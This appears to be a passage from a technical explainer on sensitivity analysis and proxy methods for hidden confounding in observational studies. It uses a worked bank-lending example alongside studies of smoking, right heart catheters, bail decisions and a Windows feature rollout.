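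Timing can provide a negative control. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines in US veterans that used infections in the first ten days after vaccination as the control, because the vaccine could not yet have had any effect. A method that found protection in those ten days would also be unreliable for later infections.

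The bank could do something similar if it later learned from a credit bureau which applicants had missed a household bill in the week before they applied. The officers did not know about these missed bills, and their decisions cannot have affected bills that were already overdue. Suppose half of the people who had lost a job missed a bill, compared with 10% of the others. About 14% of approved applicants would have missed one, compared with 38% of refused applicants. Because all the applicants' forms were identical, this gap would show that the officers had used information that was not on the form.

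An apparent effect on a negative control would not show that the hidden variable predicted default. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's pitfalls, explains that measurement error or missing data can also produce such an effect, so it need not mean that the main result is confounded. Finding no effect is not conclusive either, because two biases may cancel out, or the hidden variable may affect the main outcome but not the control.

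### Correcting the estimate with two proxies

A negative control can reveal a hidden confounder without showing how much it affects the estimate. Proximal inference uses two proxies for the hidden variable to correct the estimate. *Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data* (2024) describes them as a negative control outcome, as above, and a negative control exposure, which is related to the hidden variable but has no direct effect on the outcome of interest.

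For the bank, the first proxy could be the missed bill. The second could be whether someone applied during working hours, which is more common among people who have lost a job but does not itself affect repayment. Suppose the bank's data look like this:

| | People | Missed a bill | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, applied in working hours | 200 | 20% | 17.5% |
| Approved, applied at other times | 500 | 11.6% | 7% |
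| All approved | 700 | 14% | 10% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 21.2% | unknown |

The first two rows differ by 8.4 percentage points in missed bills and 10.5 in defaults. Both differences arise because more of the daytime applicants had lost a job, so each extra point of missed bills corresponds to 1.25 extra points of default. Missed bills were 7.2 points more common among all applicants than among approved ones, which adds 9 points (7.2 × 1.25) to the estimated default risk and raises it from 10% to the correct 19%.

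Adding the missed bill to the model as another covariate would raise the estimate only to about 11%, because many people who have lost a job pay their bills on time. The proximal method uses the second proxy to estimate how imperfect the first one is. More generally, it solves for a "bridge function" of the first proxy whose average matches the average outcome at every value of the second.

The correction fails if the proxies are connected in some other way. For example, shift workers might apply during the day and also miss bills because their pay is irregular. The bank could not detect this from the table, so it would have to justify its choice of proxies with what it knew about its applicants.

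Researchers have often tried the method on data from 5,735 seriously ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a right heart catheter, a tube that measures heart function, within 24 hours of admission. The proxies were four blood measurements, two of each type. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) estimated how much the procedure reduced survival over the next 30 days. The estimated average reduction was 1.25 days with ordinary regression and 1.80 days with the proximal method, so hidden differences between patients seemed to have made the procedure look less harmful than it was.

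*Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) later used the same data to study 30-day survival. Its proximal analysis estimated that the procedure lowered the survival rate by 4.3 percentage points. The estimate was 6.1 points both in an earlier analysis that assumed no hidden confounding and in an earlier proximal analysis that used a linear bridge function. The correction therefore made the apparent harm larger, smaller or no different, depending on the outcome and the form of the bridge function. No trial in these papers shows which estimate is right.

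The chosen proxies may also be invalid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) develops a version of the method that allows some candidate proxies to be invalid, and applies it to the same patients. This version depends less on any one proxy, but analysts still need to assume that enough of them are valid.

### Recovering unrecorded facts from notes

Sometimes someone has written down the information that a dataset lacks, as in the bail forms in Harris County and the advisers' comments in Georgia. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) propose a systematic way to find such information.

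In three databases of intensive care patients, mechanical ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it, even after adjustment for recorded measures of severity. Doctors would not believe this result. The likely explanation is that doctors ventilated patients who were sicker than the data showed.

A doctor may struggle to list everything that influences both ventilation and survival, so Plečko and colleagues suggest showing the doctor two patients who, from their records, looked equally likely to receive ventilation, only one of whom received it, and asking why. Since the recorded facts don't explain the difference, the answer is more likely to be something unrecorded. The doctor must be able to put the reason into words, so the method can miss decisions based on intuition.

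The researchers tested the idea using clinical notes in place of doctors. A language model learned to predict ventilation from the recorded data and the notes. For 2,000 matched pairs, they deleted each medical concept that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes and recorded whether the predicted chance of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. They judged 17 of the 20 concepts found most often to be plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

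Adding these concepts to the analysis did not significantly change the estimated effect of ventilation, which still looked harmful. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes were too incomplete, since they mentioned even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients. Finding out which variables are missing is therefore easier than recovering their values for each patient. A hospital could use the list of concepts to decide what staff should record in future.

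*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to suggest possible hidden confounders and impute their values. The suggestions may be useful, but imputed values cannot replace facts the model was never given. For example, a language model given only the loan forms could not determine which applicants had lost a job.

Notes can help even when they do not state the hidden fact. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) uses language models to infer two proxies from text and then applies the proximal method. This makes proxies easier to find, but two proxies from the same note may be correlated because of the writer's habits. A doctor who writes detailed notes tends to mention more of everything, and the correction would use that correlation as evidence about the patient.

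## Sensitivity analysis: how strong a hidden confounder would have to be

A bank often has no trial, proxy or written notes to reveal what its loan officers knew. It can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change its conclusions. The result does not show whether such a confounder exists, but people who know how the officers worked can judge whether one that strong is plausible.

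### Smoking and lung cancer

The best-known early sensitivity analysis appeared in *Smoking and lung cancer*, a 1959 review by Cornfield and colleagues. According to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), the objection they found hardest to answer was that some unmeasured characteristic might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Nobody could rule this out without a controlled experiment on people.

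Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk. Cornfield and colleagues calculated how much more common a hidden confounder would have to be among smokers than among non-smokers to produce these ratios by itself.

Suppose smoking has no effect, and the characteristic is an inherited trait. People with the trait have a cancer risk of r₁, and everyone else has a lower risk, r₀. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait. Then:

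risk ratio = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)]

If r₀ were zero, this would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so in general:

risk ratio ≤ p₁ / p₀

By Cornfield's inequality, a hidden trait that explained a ninefold difference in risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A trait that explained the 60-fold difference between heavy smokers and non-smokers could be present in at most one non-smoker in 60, even if every heavy smoker had it. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had suggested a plausible candidate and that finding one seemed very unlikely.

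The trait would also have to increase the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Smokers' risk is at most r₁ and non-smokers' risk is at least r₀, so the ratio of the two is at most r₁/r₀.

The argument works because the observed risk ratios are large. If smokers had only 1.2 times the risk of non-smokers, many ordinary differences between the two groups could explain the increase.

### The E-value

A trait that only just met both of Cornfield's conditions would still be too weak. Let a be the factor by which the trait multiplies the risk of cancer, and b the number of times more common it is among smokers. The risk ratio is largest when every smoker has the trait and a share 1/b of non-smokers do:

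largest possible risk ratio = ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 9, the limit is only 4.8. Ding and VanderWeele showed in 2016 that the same limit applies to any hidden variable, not only to a trait that people either have or lack.

The E-value is the strength a hidden variable would need if both links were equally strong. Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

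Here RR is the observed risk ratio. The E-value is 17.5 for a risk ratio of 9, and about 1.7 for a risk ratio of 1.2. It has become popular because researchers can calculate it from a published result in seconds. Critics object that the calculation requires no knowledge of the subject.

### Limits on the odds of a decision

Two other widely used models limit only the link between the hidden variable and the decision. They allow the hidden variable to predict the outcome perfectly, so an analyst has only one number to choose.

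Rosenbaum's model, from the 1980s, compares two people with the same covariates but different values of the hidden variable, u and u′. It assumes that their odds of receiving the decision differ by at most a factor of Γ:

1/Γ ≤ odds(D = 1 | X, u) / odds(D = 1 | X, u′) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, one of two people with identical records may have had twice the other's odds of approval.

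Rosenbaum designed the model for studies of matched pairs. Suppose researchers pair smokers with non-smokers who have the same covariates. In 100 of these pairs, exactly one person dies of lung cancer, and in 90 of the 100 it is the smoker. If smoking had no effect and there were no hidden confounding, it would be the smoker in about 50.

With hidden confounding, the chance that the person who died was the smoker could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 5 this is 83%, and 90 or more deaths among the smokers would occur only about 4% of the time. At Γ = 6 that rises to about 14%, so by the usual 5% standard the breakdown value is slightly above 5. Without an allowance for chance, it would be 9, the value at which 90 deaths among the smokers are expected.

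Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, instead compares a person's odds with the average odds for everyone who has the same covariates:

1/Λ ≤ odds(D = 1 | X, U) / odds(D = 1 | X) ≤ Λ

De Bartolomeis and colleagues used this model to compare trials with observational data, although they wrote Γ instead of Λ. One advantage of the model is that the bank can estimate the average odds from its own files.

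Tan's model also leads to simple limits on the missing outcomes. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, use Bayes' theorem to show that each outcome can be at most Λ times as common, and at least 1/Λ times as common, among refused applicants as among approved ones. If μ is the default rate among approved applicants, the rate among refused applicants is therefore

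- at most the smaller of Λμ and 1 − (1 − μ)/Λ
- at least the larger of μ/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − μ)

In the loan example, μ is 10%. If Λ is 2, refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate between 5% and 20%, so the risk for all 1,000 applicants is between 8.5% and 13%. If lending is profitable only below a 15% risk, the bank can still approve this application. That conclusion no longer holds if the risk for refused applicants could be above 26.7%, which is about 2.7 times μ, so the breakdown value of Λ is about 2.7.

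### Shares of variation

Cinelli and Hazlett's 2020 paper, *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, measures the strength of a hidden variable by how much variation it explains in a linear regression. The first measure, R²_D, is the share of the variation in the decision that the hidden variable explains, after accounting for the covariates. The second, R²_Y, is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains, after accounting for both the covariates and the decision. The size of the resulting error in the estimated effect of the decision is:

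error = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × SD(Y | D, X) / SD(D | X)

The two standard deviations (SD) measure the variation left in the outcome and the decision after the regressions. Analysts can calculate both from the data, so only the two R² values are unknown.

The robustness value is the R² that would reduce the estimated effect to zero if both links were equally strong. It therefore plays the same role as the E-value, but on a scale from 0% to 100%. Let f² be the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the decision explains, divided by the share it does not explain. Then:

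robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

### One confounder, several numbers

The loan example shows how differently these methods can measure the same confounder. Most of them need outcomes for both groups, so suppose another lender gives the same loan to the 300 people the bank refused, and 120 of them (40%) default, compared with 10% of the bank's customers. Job loss explains the whole gap, but an analyst who sees only the application forms might conclude that the bank's customers default less because the bank treats its borrowers better.

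| Measure | Comparison | Value for job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the decision, as a risk ratio | Share who had lost a job: 70% of refused applicants, 10% of approved | 7 |
| Link to the outcome, as a risk ratio | Default risk: 55% with job loss, 5% without | 11 |
| Rosenbaum's Γ | Odds of approval: 7 to 1 without job loss, 1 to 3 with it | 21 |
| Tan's Λ | Odds of approval: 7 to 3 on average, 1 to 3 with job loss | 7 |
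| Tan's Λ, with default as the hidden variable | Odds of approval: 7 to 3 on average, 7 to 12 for people who would default | 4 |
| R²_D | Share of variation in approval | 37.5% |
| R²_Y | Share of remaining variation in default | 23.3% |

With the two R² values and the standard deviations in this example, Cinelli and Hazlett's formula gives an error of 0.374 × 0.802 = 0.30, which matches the 30-point gap between the two default rates.

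An expert who says that nothing missing from the form could change the odds of approval by more than a factor of ten must therefore specify which odds are being compared. Job loss stays within this limit under Tan's model but exceeds it under Rosenbaum's. For the same hidden variable, Γ is at least Λ and at most Λ².

The fifth row uses Tan's original version of the model, in which the potential outcome itself is the hidden variable. It gives a strength of 4, the same as the earlier comparison with a trial. This is lower than 7 because job loss does not predict default perfectly.

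With a limit of 4, the highest possible risk for all applicants is 19%, which is the true figure. If the bank sets the limit at 7 by reasoning about job loss, the highest possible risk rises to 28%. The higher limit is safe, but it allows for a hidden fact that is as closely linked to approval as job loss is but predicts default much better.

It is a common mistake to dismiss a hidden variable because one of its two links is below the E-value or robustness value. In the table, the refused applicants' default rate is four times as high, so the E-value is 4 + √12, or about 7.5, and the robustness value is 31%. Job loss falls short of each threshold on one link, yet it explains the entire gap because its other link is stronger.

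Some researchers consider limits on odds too hard to interpret. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) instead assumes that people belong to a small number of hidden types, such as different skill levels, and varies the number of types. In data from a well-known study of job training, the estimated effect of training with two types was either four or eight times as large as with one. With three or more, the range was as wide as with no limit on the types. The method also needs assumptions about the distribution of outcomes within each type.

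### Sharp bounds

Bounds are sharp if they are as narrow as the data and assumptions allow, so that every value between them is possible. Bounds that are not sharp can still be valid, meaning they contain the true value, but they can make a conclusion look more fragile than it is. If a small Λ produces a range that includes zero, the range may include zero because of hidden confounding or only because the calculation is crude. This problem also occurs outside Tan's model. *Smoking and lung cancer* led to simple formulas, but *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) notes that bounds based on Ding and VanderWeele's formula are not always sharp.

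The most influential method for Tan's model came from Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya in 2019 and uses weights. If a hospital tests half of the patients with a given record, each tested patient normally gets a weight of 2, to represent themselves and one untested patient. Hidden confounding makes the right weight for each patient uncertain. When Λ is 2, it can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. The method finds the weights within these limits that give the highest and lowest average outcomes.

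Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with clear scans and 1,000 with abnormal scans, and tests half of each group. Among the tested patients, all of those with abnormal scans are ill and none of those with clear scans are. The older method would weight the ill patients by 3 and the others by 1.5, giving an overall illness rate of 67%. Reversing the weights gives 33%.

But with these weights, the 500 tested patients with abnormal scans represent 1,500 people, when the hospital knows there were only 1,000. Tan's model limits how much more common illness can be among untested patients than among tested patients with the same scan. Since no tested patient with a clear scan was ill, no untested one can be either. By the same reasoning, every patient with an abnormal scan is ill. The sharp answer is therefore exactly 50%, however large Λ is.

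Dorn and Guo (2021) show in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that the older bounds are too wide in almost every application. The excess width can be arbitrarily large, and it is greatest when the covariates predict the outcome well.

The obvious solution is to require the weights to reproduce the known mix of patients. This means matching their average age, the share with each scan result, the share of older patients with each scan result, and infinitely many other quantities. Tan recognized these requirements but thought it impractical to impose them all. Dorn and Guo proved that a single requirement is enough for each bound.

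For the upper bound, Dorn and Guo's method, called quantile balancing, requires the weights to reproduce the average of an outcome cutoff, or quantile, that the analyst estimates separately for each set of covariates. A share Λ/(Λ + 1) of treated people with those covariates have outcomes below the cutoff, which is two thirds when Λ is 2. In the worst case, people with outcomes above the cutoff had the lowest odds of treatment that the model allows, and people below it had the highest. If the analyst estimates the cutoffs badly, the bounds become too wide, not too narrow, at least in large samples.

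They tried quantile balancing on a survey of 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. After adjustment for eight covariates, union members earned about 26% more than other workers. Economists had long suspected that skill, which the survey did not fully capture, explained part of this gap, because skilled workers may be more likely both to get union jobs and to earn high wages. With Λ = 2, the older method's confidence interval included zero, while the interval from quantile balancing did not.

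Narrower bounds are more likely to miss part of the sharp range in small samples. In one simulation with 500 cases, intervals from quantile balancing were meant to contain the whole sharp range 90% of the time but did so about 85% of the time. The older intervals always contained it because they were much too wide.

### Doubly valid estimates

Analysts must estimate every input to these bounds. Quantile balancing gives valid bounds only if the estimated probabilities of treatment are correct, and its guarantees apply only to continuous outcomes, such as wages.

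Dorn and colleagues removed both restrictions by adding a model of the outcome, much as the doubly robust method for runtime confounding does. Their bounds are "doubly sharp", meaning that if the cutoffs are right, the bounds are sharp when either the treatment model or the outcome model is right. They are also "doubly valid", meaning that if the cutoffs are wrong but either model is right, the bounds may be too wide but will still contain the true effect, given enough data and a large enough Λ. For this second guarantee, the outcome model has to be right for a modified outcome that the analyst calculates from the estimated cutoffs.

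Yes-or-no outcomes such as default are simpler, because the cutoffs follow directly from the estimated risk. The bounds are valid if either model is correct, and they are also sharp if the outcome model is correct.

No estimator of this kind can correct a poor choice of Λ. The guarantees allow for errors in modelling the recorded data, but they can fail if a hidden variable is stronger than the analyst assumed.

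In the right heart catheter study of 5,735 seriously ill patients, the procedure reduced 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points, assuming no hidden confounding. The older method gave a breakdown value of 1.17 for Λ, and the new one gave 1.23. After allowing for chance, the evidence of harm disappeared at a Λ of about 1.12. A hidden confounder that changed a patient's odds of getting the catheter by only about 12% could therefore be enough to remove that evidence.

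*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding for survival outcomes* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to survival over time. Survival data are harder to analyse because researchers lose contact with some patients before learning how long they survive. The extension allows this loss of contact to depend on recorded covariates and the treatment, but assumes that the hidden confounder has no further influence on it. That assumption may be false if, for example, unrecorded frailty makes patients drop out.

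For the catheter patients, the extension gave a breakdown value of about 1.2 at 30 days, close to the earlier result. The researchers also studied 686 women with breast cancer, some of whom took the drug tamoxifen as well as having chemotherapy. Tamoxifen appeared to improve their chance of surviving five years without a recurrence. The breakdown value was 1.35 with an earlier method and 1.47 with the researchers' recommended version of the new method. In a simulation, the new bounds took under two minutes to compute, compared with almost 13 hours for the earlier method.

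### Testing algorithmic bail rules

Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, used sensitivity analysis to predict what would happen if a court followed an algorithm's advice on bail. They had records of 165,055 adults charged with nonviolent offences in a large US city between 2010 and 2015, with 64 facts about the charges and the defendant in each case.

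Judges released 69% of the defendants without requiring payment (D = 1), and 15% of this group later missed a court date. They set bail for the other 31% (D = 0), and 9% of that group missed a court date. The overall rate was 13%.

The researchers used about half of the cases to model the risk that a defendant would miss court if released without bail. They then defined a series of rules, each of which releases everyone whose predicted risk is at or below some threshold, such as 10%, and sets bail for everyone else.

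The records show the outcome of a rule's decision only when the judge made the same decision. In other cases, analysts have to estimate the outcome. The usual method assumes unconfoundedness, which fails if judges acted on signs of unreliability that aren't in the records.

#### The model

Jung and colleagues gave each defendant a hidden variable, u, to stand for everything relevant that the judge saw and the records omit. Three equations describe how u affects the case:

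- log-odds of missing court if released = α₀ + α₁ × (estimated risk if released) + α₂u
- log-odds of missing court if bail is set = β₀ + β₁ × (estimated risk with bail) + β₂u
- log-odds that the judge sets bail = γ₀ + γ₁ × (estimated chance of bail) + γ₂u

They estimated the three quantities in brackets from the other half of the cases and fitted the equations to 10,000 cases they had set aside. They sorted these cases into ten groups by estimated risk and let the coefficients differ between groups.

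The sensitivity parameters are α₂, β₂ and γ₂. In the methods above, an analyst tries fixed values one at a time. Jung and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters' possible values. They assumed that u follows a standard normal distribution and that all three parameters are positive, so that defendants who seem riskier are more likely both to face bail and to miss court.

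Under the prior for the first group, a one-standard-deviation increase in u roughly doubles the odds at the median and has a 5% chance of raising them more than sevenfold. Neighbouring groups have similar values.

#### The results

The researchers reported three main findings.

1. The usual method was too optimistic about rules that release almost everyone. Defendants for whom judges had set bail were probably riskier than their records suggested. It was too pessimistic about rules that set bail for almost everyone, because the people judges had released were probably safer than their records suggested.
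2. The range of likely results became wider as a rule moved further from what judges already did, because the records contained less direct evidence about it.
3. Some rules would still release more than 69% of defendants while keeping the share who miss court below 13%.

The direction of the first correction comes from the assumption that all three parameters are positive. If judges had set bail for people who seemed nervous but were no less likely to return, the researchers could not have discovered it with this model. The results barely changed when they varied the number of groups and the spread of one part of the prior, but these checks still assumed that the parameters were positive.

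The strength of hidden confounding cannot be estimated from the data, so the answer depends partly on the prior and the form of the equations. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The third finding is therefore good evidence that moderate hidden confounding of the expected kind would not eliminate the benefit of these rules, but it cannot rule out stronger confounding.

#### Checks on simulated cases

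To test the method, the researchers used all the recorded facts to simulate a decision and both potential outcomes for every defendant. They then ran the analysis with only some of those facts: age; age and gender; or age, gender and the number of court dates previously missed. The withheld facts served as hidden confounders of known strength.

In all three versions, the method's 95% range contained the true results, and it was narrower when the analysis included more facts. An earlier method from some of the same researchers assumed a yes-or-no hidden variable that could double the odds of bail and of missing court, or triple them in a more extreme version. Its ranges often missed the true results and stayed about the same width however much information was hidden.

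This is a fair test of whether the method can handle missing facts like those in the records. It is a weaker test for facts that courts don't record, such as a defendant's manner, which may affect judges and outcomes differently.

Jung and colleagues also found that hidden confounding made the ranking of defendants only slightly less accurate. In the simulated data, rules based only on the outcomes of released defendants performed almost as well as rules based on everyone's outcomes. They prove that the ranking of groups is correct if judges release everyone below a fixed level of true risk and if the log-odds of missing court are normally distributed with the same spread in every group.

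The ranking of groups by risk can be wrong when hidden factors make risk vary more within one group than another. In one hypothetical example, judges see that young men have a 20% risk of missing court and set bail for all of them, but release all young women, whose risk is 5%, and all older people, whose risk is 10%. If the records include age but not gender, young people appear to have a 5% risk, compared with 10% for older people, because only the young women were released. Young men outnumber young women four to one, so the true risk for young people is 17%.

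## Choosing and defending the assumed strength of confounding

In the loan example, the bank can safely approve the application if Λ is 2 but not if it is 4. The bank's records are equally consistent with both values, so the decision depends on a value of Λ that the bank cannot estimate from them.

Hu and Westling (2025), in *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, divide a sensitivity analysis into four steps. The first three are calculations and end with the breakdown value. The fourth is to judge whether hidden confounding of that strength is plausible, which requires knowledge from outside the data. Not all methods papers give guidance on this step; Baitairian and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for ways to choose the parameter.

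### Benchmarking against recorded covariates

In benchmarking, analysts leave out an observed covariate, measure how much confounding this causes, and use the result as a guide to how much a hidden variable might cause.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 other applications that match in every respect except whether the applicant missed a credit card payment in the past year. Officers approved 640 of the 800 people who had not missed one (odds of 4 to 1) and 60 of the 200 who had (odds of 3 to 7). Without the missed-payment column, an analyst would see 700 approvals in 1,000, or odds of 7 to 3. Those odds are off by a factor of 1.7 for the first group and 5.4 for the second. Λ has to cover every applicant, so the benchmark is the larger factor, 5.4.

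The table applies this benchmark to the original loan example, along with a second one from a similar comparison of homeowners and other applicants.

| Covariate left out | Approval rates | Benchmark for Λ | Highest possible default risk in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 30% with, 80% without | 5.4 | 23% |
| Owns a home | 75% with, 65% without | 1.3 | 11% |

The true risk is 19%. An analyst who chose missed payments as the benchmark would have a range that includes it, while one who chose home ownership would wrongly conclude that the loan was safe. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this a moral hazard, because choosing weak covariates makes a result look more robust. They want researchers to argue that each benchmark is probably among the strongest predictors of the decision or the outcome.

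*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) describes a general version for Tan's model. Analysts drop a covariate, recalculate each case's weight, and find the Λ that would allow the same largest error. They can also drop several covariates at once if they suspect that several facts are missing.

Cinelli and Hazlett's main example illustrates a good justification. In a survey about the war in Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable views of peace than similar people from the same village. The robustness value was 13.9%. The researchers used gender as their benchmark because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence but knew almost nothing else about the individuals they harmed, so few other characteristics could have mattered as much. A hidden variable as strong as gender would explain 1% of the remaining variation in who was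 injured and 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes, and could reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A variable three times as strong could reduce it to 32%, and the estimate might then no longer be statistically significant.

### How naive benchmarks mislead

A benchmark can be wrong even when the analyst knows exactly how the hidden variable compares with a recorded one. Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate this with a simulation, which they also set out step by step in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*. The decision D has no effect on the outcome Y. A recorded covariate X and a hidden variable Z are unrelated to each other and equally important:

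D = X + Z + noise

Y = X + Z + noise

Without Z, a regression of Y on D and X gives an estimated effect of 0.5. An analyst who correctly believes that Z is as strong as X might measure how strongly X is associated with D and Y, and use those values as the R² values for Z. X explains 33% of the variation in D and, in the regression without Z, 10% of the variation in Y that D leaves unexplained. With these values, the estimate falls only to 0.31, so the analyst would conclude that a confounder as strong as X could not explain the whole effect, even though Z does.

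Both measurements are too low. The first is too low because X explains a third of all the variation in D, while the error formula needs Z's share of the variation that remains after accounting for X, which is a half. The second is too low because X and Z become linked among cases with the same D. If X is high in such a case, Z is probably low, because X, Z and the noise add up to D. The low Z offsets part of X's effect on Y, so X looks less important than it is. Z explains 33% of the remaining variation in Y, not 10%.

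Cinelli and Hazlett's formal method corrects both problems. The analyst states how many times as strong as X the hidden variable could be, and the method converts this into the right R² values. For the link with the decision, it divides the share of variance X explains by the share X leaves unexplained, which here gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. In the simulation, the corrected estimate is zero, as it should be. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reports a similar simulation with a different sensitivity model, in which the naive benchmark drastically underestimated one of the model's two parameters. The paper therefore uses a formal benchmark in its study of policing in New York.

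Another popular comparison, from the economist Emily Oster's 2019 method, has a similar weakness. It uses a ratio that, as Cinelli and Hazlett show, depends on how the hidden and recorded variables are related to both the decision and the outcome. Researchers often take a ratio of 1 to mean that the two are equally related to the decision, but a hidden variable with half the recorded variable's influence on both the decision and the outcome would also have a ratio of 1.

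Formal benchmarks are hard to interpret because they concern only the part of a hidden variable that the recorded covariates do not already predict. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) points out that researchers find this part difficult to reason about. For example, a loan officer may have a good sense of how much job loss mattered, but not of how much it mattered beyond what income and credit history already indicated.

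Researchers continue to extend benchmarking to new settings, such as studies that compare how two groups change over time (*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2026). But no version can show that the recorded variables include the most important one. Both *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* and *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) caution that benchmarking cannot rule out hidden confounders.

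### Judging a breakdown value

Using a breakdown value avoids having to choose a strength of confounding in advance. The bank's is about 2.7, so the bank can ask people who know the officers' work whether anything missing from the form could have changed an applicant's odds of approval by that factor. Each breakdown value applies to only one conclusion. If lending were profitable only below a 12% risk, the bank's breakdown value would be about 1.7.

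Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a safe threshold for the robustness value. A value of 15% gives little reassurance when nobody knows why people received the treatment, but it may be enough when researchers know that the recorded covariates account for nearly all of the selection into treatment.

One way to judge a breakdown value is to compare it with specific candidate confounders. *Causality or confounding?* does this for the association between ultra-processed food and weight gain. Confounders with small to moderate links to both could explain the association away, and the researchers identified several candidates, including a tendency to overeat. This tendency's link to weight gain was strong enough, but they lacked the data to estimate its link to diet reliably, so they could not complete the comparison.

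*The impossible confounder* instead considers hypothetical traits that might explain the apparent benefit of COVID-19 vaccines. It assumes that a trait is between 1.1 and 10 times as common among vaccinated people and calculates how many times it would have to multiply the risk of the disease. The calculation requires only that the product of these two ratios equal the observed risk ratio, which understates how strong a confounder must be. If the risk ratio is 5 and the trait is five times as common among vaccinated people, a trait with no effect on the disease would satisfy this rule, but by Ding and VanderWeele's formula even a trait with an enormous effect could not quite explain the risk ratio. The error is cautious because it understates the case for the vaccines.

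### Expert judgement and explicit models

Experts may find it easier to judge a particular hidden fact than an abstract limit on the odds. Suppose the bank's former officers remember that applicants often mentioned losing a job, and remember approving about a quarter of those who did. That would put Λ at 7, far above the breakdown value, and the resulting range of risks would be too wide to settle what the bank should do.

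The bank can get a narrower range by modelling job loss explicitly. Suppose another lender's records suggest that 55% of borrowers who have recently lost a job default, but the bank does not know how many of its applicants had. If 200 had, the officers approved 50 of them, who would account for 27.5 of the 70 defaults on file. The remaining 42.5 defaults would have come from the other 650 borrowers, a rate of 6.5%. The risk for all 1,000 applicants would then be 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 6.5%, or about 16%.

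| Applicants who had lost a job | Default risk for all applicants |
|---|---|
| 200 | 16% |
| 280 | 19% |
| 360 | 22% |

The risk is above 15% in every row, so the bank should refuse the application even though it is unsure how common job loss was. This conclusion assumes that job loss is the only confounder and that the 55% figure applies to the bank's own applicants.

Jun and Zincenko argue for explicit models because researchers need to know what a departure from unconfoundedness represents before they can judge how plausible it is or how much weight its results deserve. They are responding to Rosenbaum and others, who have held that a sensitivity parameter does not always need a real-world meaning, because what matters is that unconfoundedness may fail for some reason.

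This argument is stronger than their own example, in which the parameter is the number of hidden types of people. Under their assumptions, the job-training data were consistent with two, three or four types. Only assuming two types gave a useful conclusion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would rule out a third. The number of types is also a poor measure of the strength of confounding. Job loss divides the bank's applicants into only two types, yet it makes the true risk almost twice the recorded one.

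### A test against an experiment

Researchers can seldom check their assumptions about the strength of confounding, because they rarely learn the true effect. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a case where this was possible. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 computers. In a similar group of about 445,000 computers, 4.5% had the feature because their users had chosen it. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effects in the second group, adjusting for the type of device and how people used it, and compared their estimates with the experiment's results.

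The study had two outcomes: a general measure of performance and the yes-or-no outcome that the feature targeted. Microsoft did not disclose what either one measured.

| | General performance | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | 0.210 | 43% decline |
| Estimate from users' own choices | 0.206 | 54% decline |
| Robustness value | 1.3% | 74.8% |

The estimate for general performance appeared fragile in the sensitivity analysis even though it was almost exactly right, while the estimate for the targeted outcome appeared very robust even though it was substantially wrong.

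The benchmarks gave the same impression. For general performance, the strongest recorded covariate was how long people used the device, with a strength of 2.3% for the outcome and 1.3% for the treatment. A hidden variable of similar strength seemed able to erase the effect, but that calculation assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variable's effects on treatment and on the outcome. The correlation for device use was only about 0.1, which would cause about a fifth of the bias.

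No recorded covariate explained more than about 0.3% of the variation in the targeted outcome. Young and Dillon considered these too weak to use as benchmarks, so they instead used the strength of device use from the analysis of general performance. A hidden variable that strong would have changed the estimate by about one percentage point, but the estimate was wrong by about 11. If hidden confounding caused the whole error, the benchmark was about ten times too small. Some of the error may have another cause, because the feature had been available for months and people who chose it could have had it for much longer than the two weeks of the experiment.

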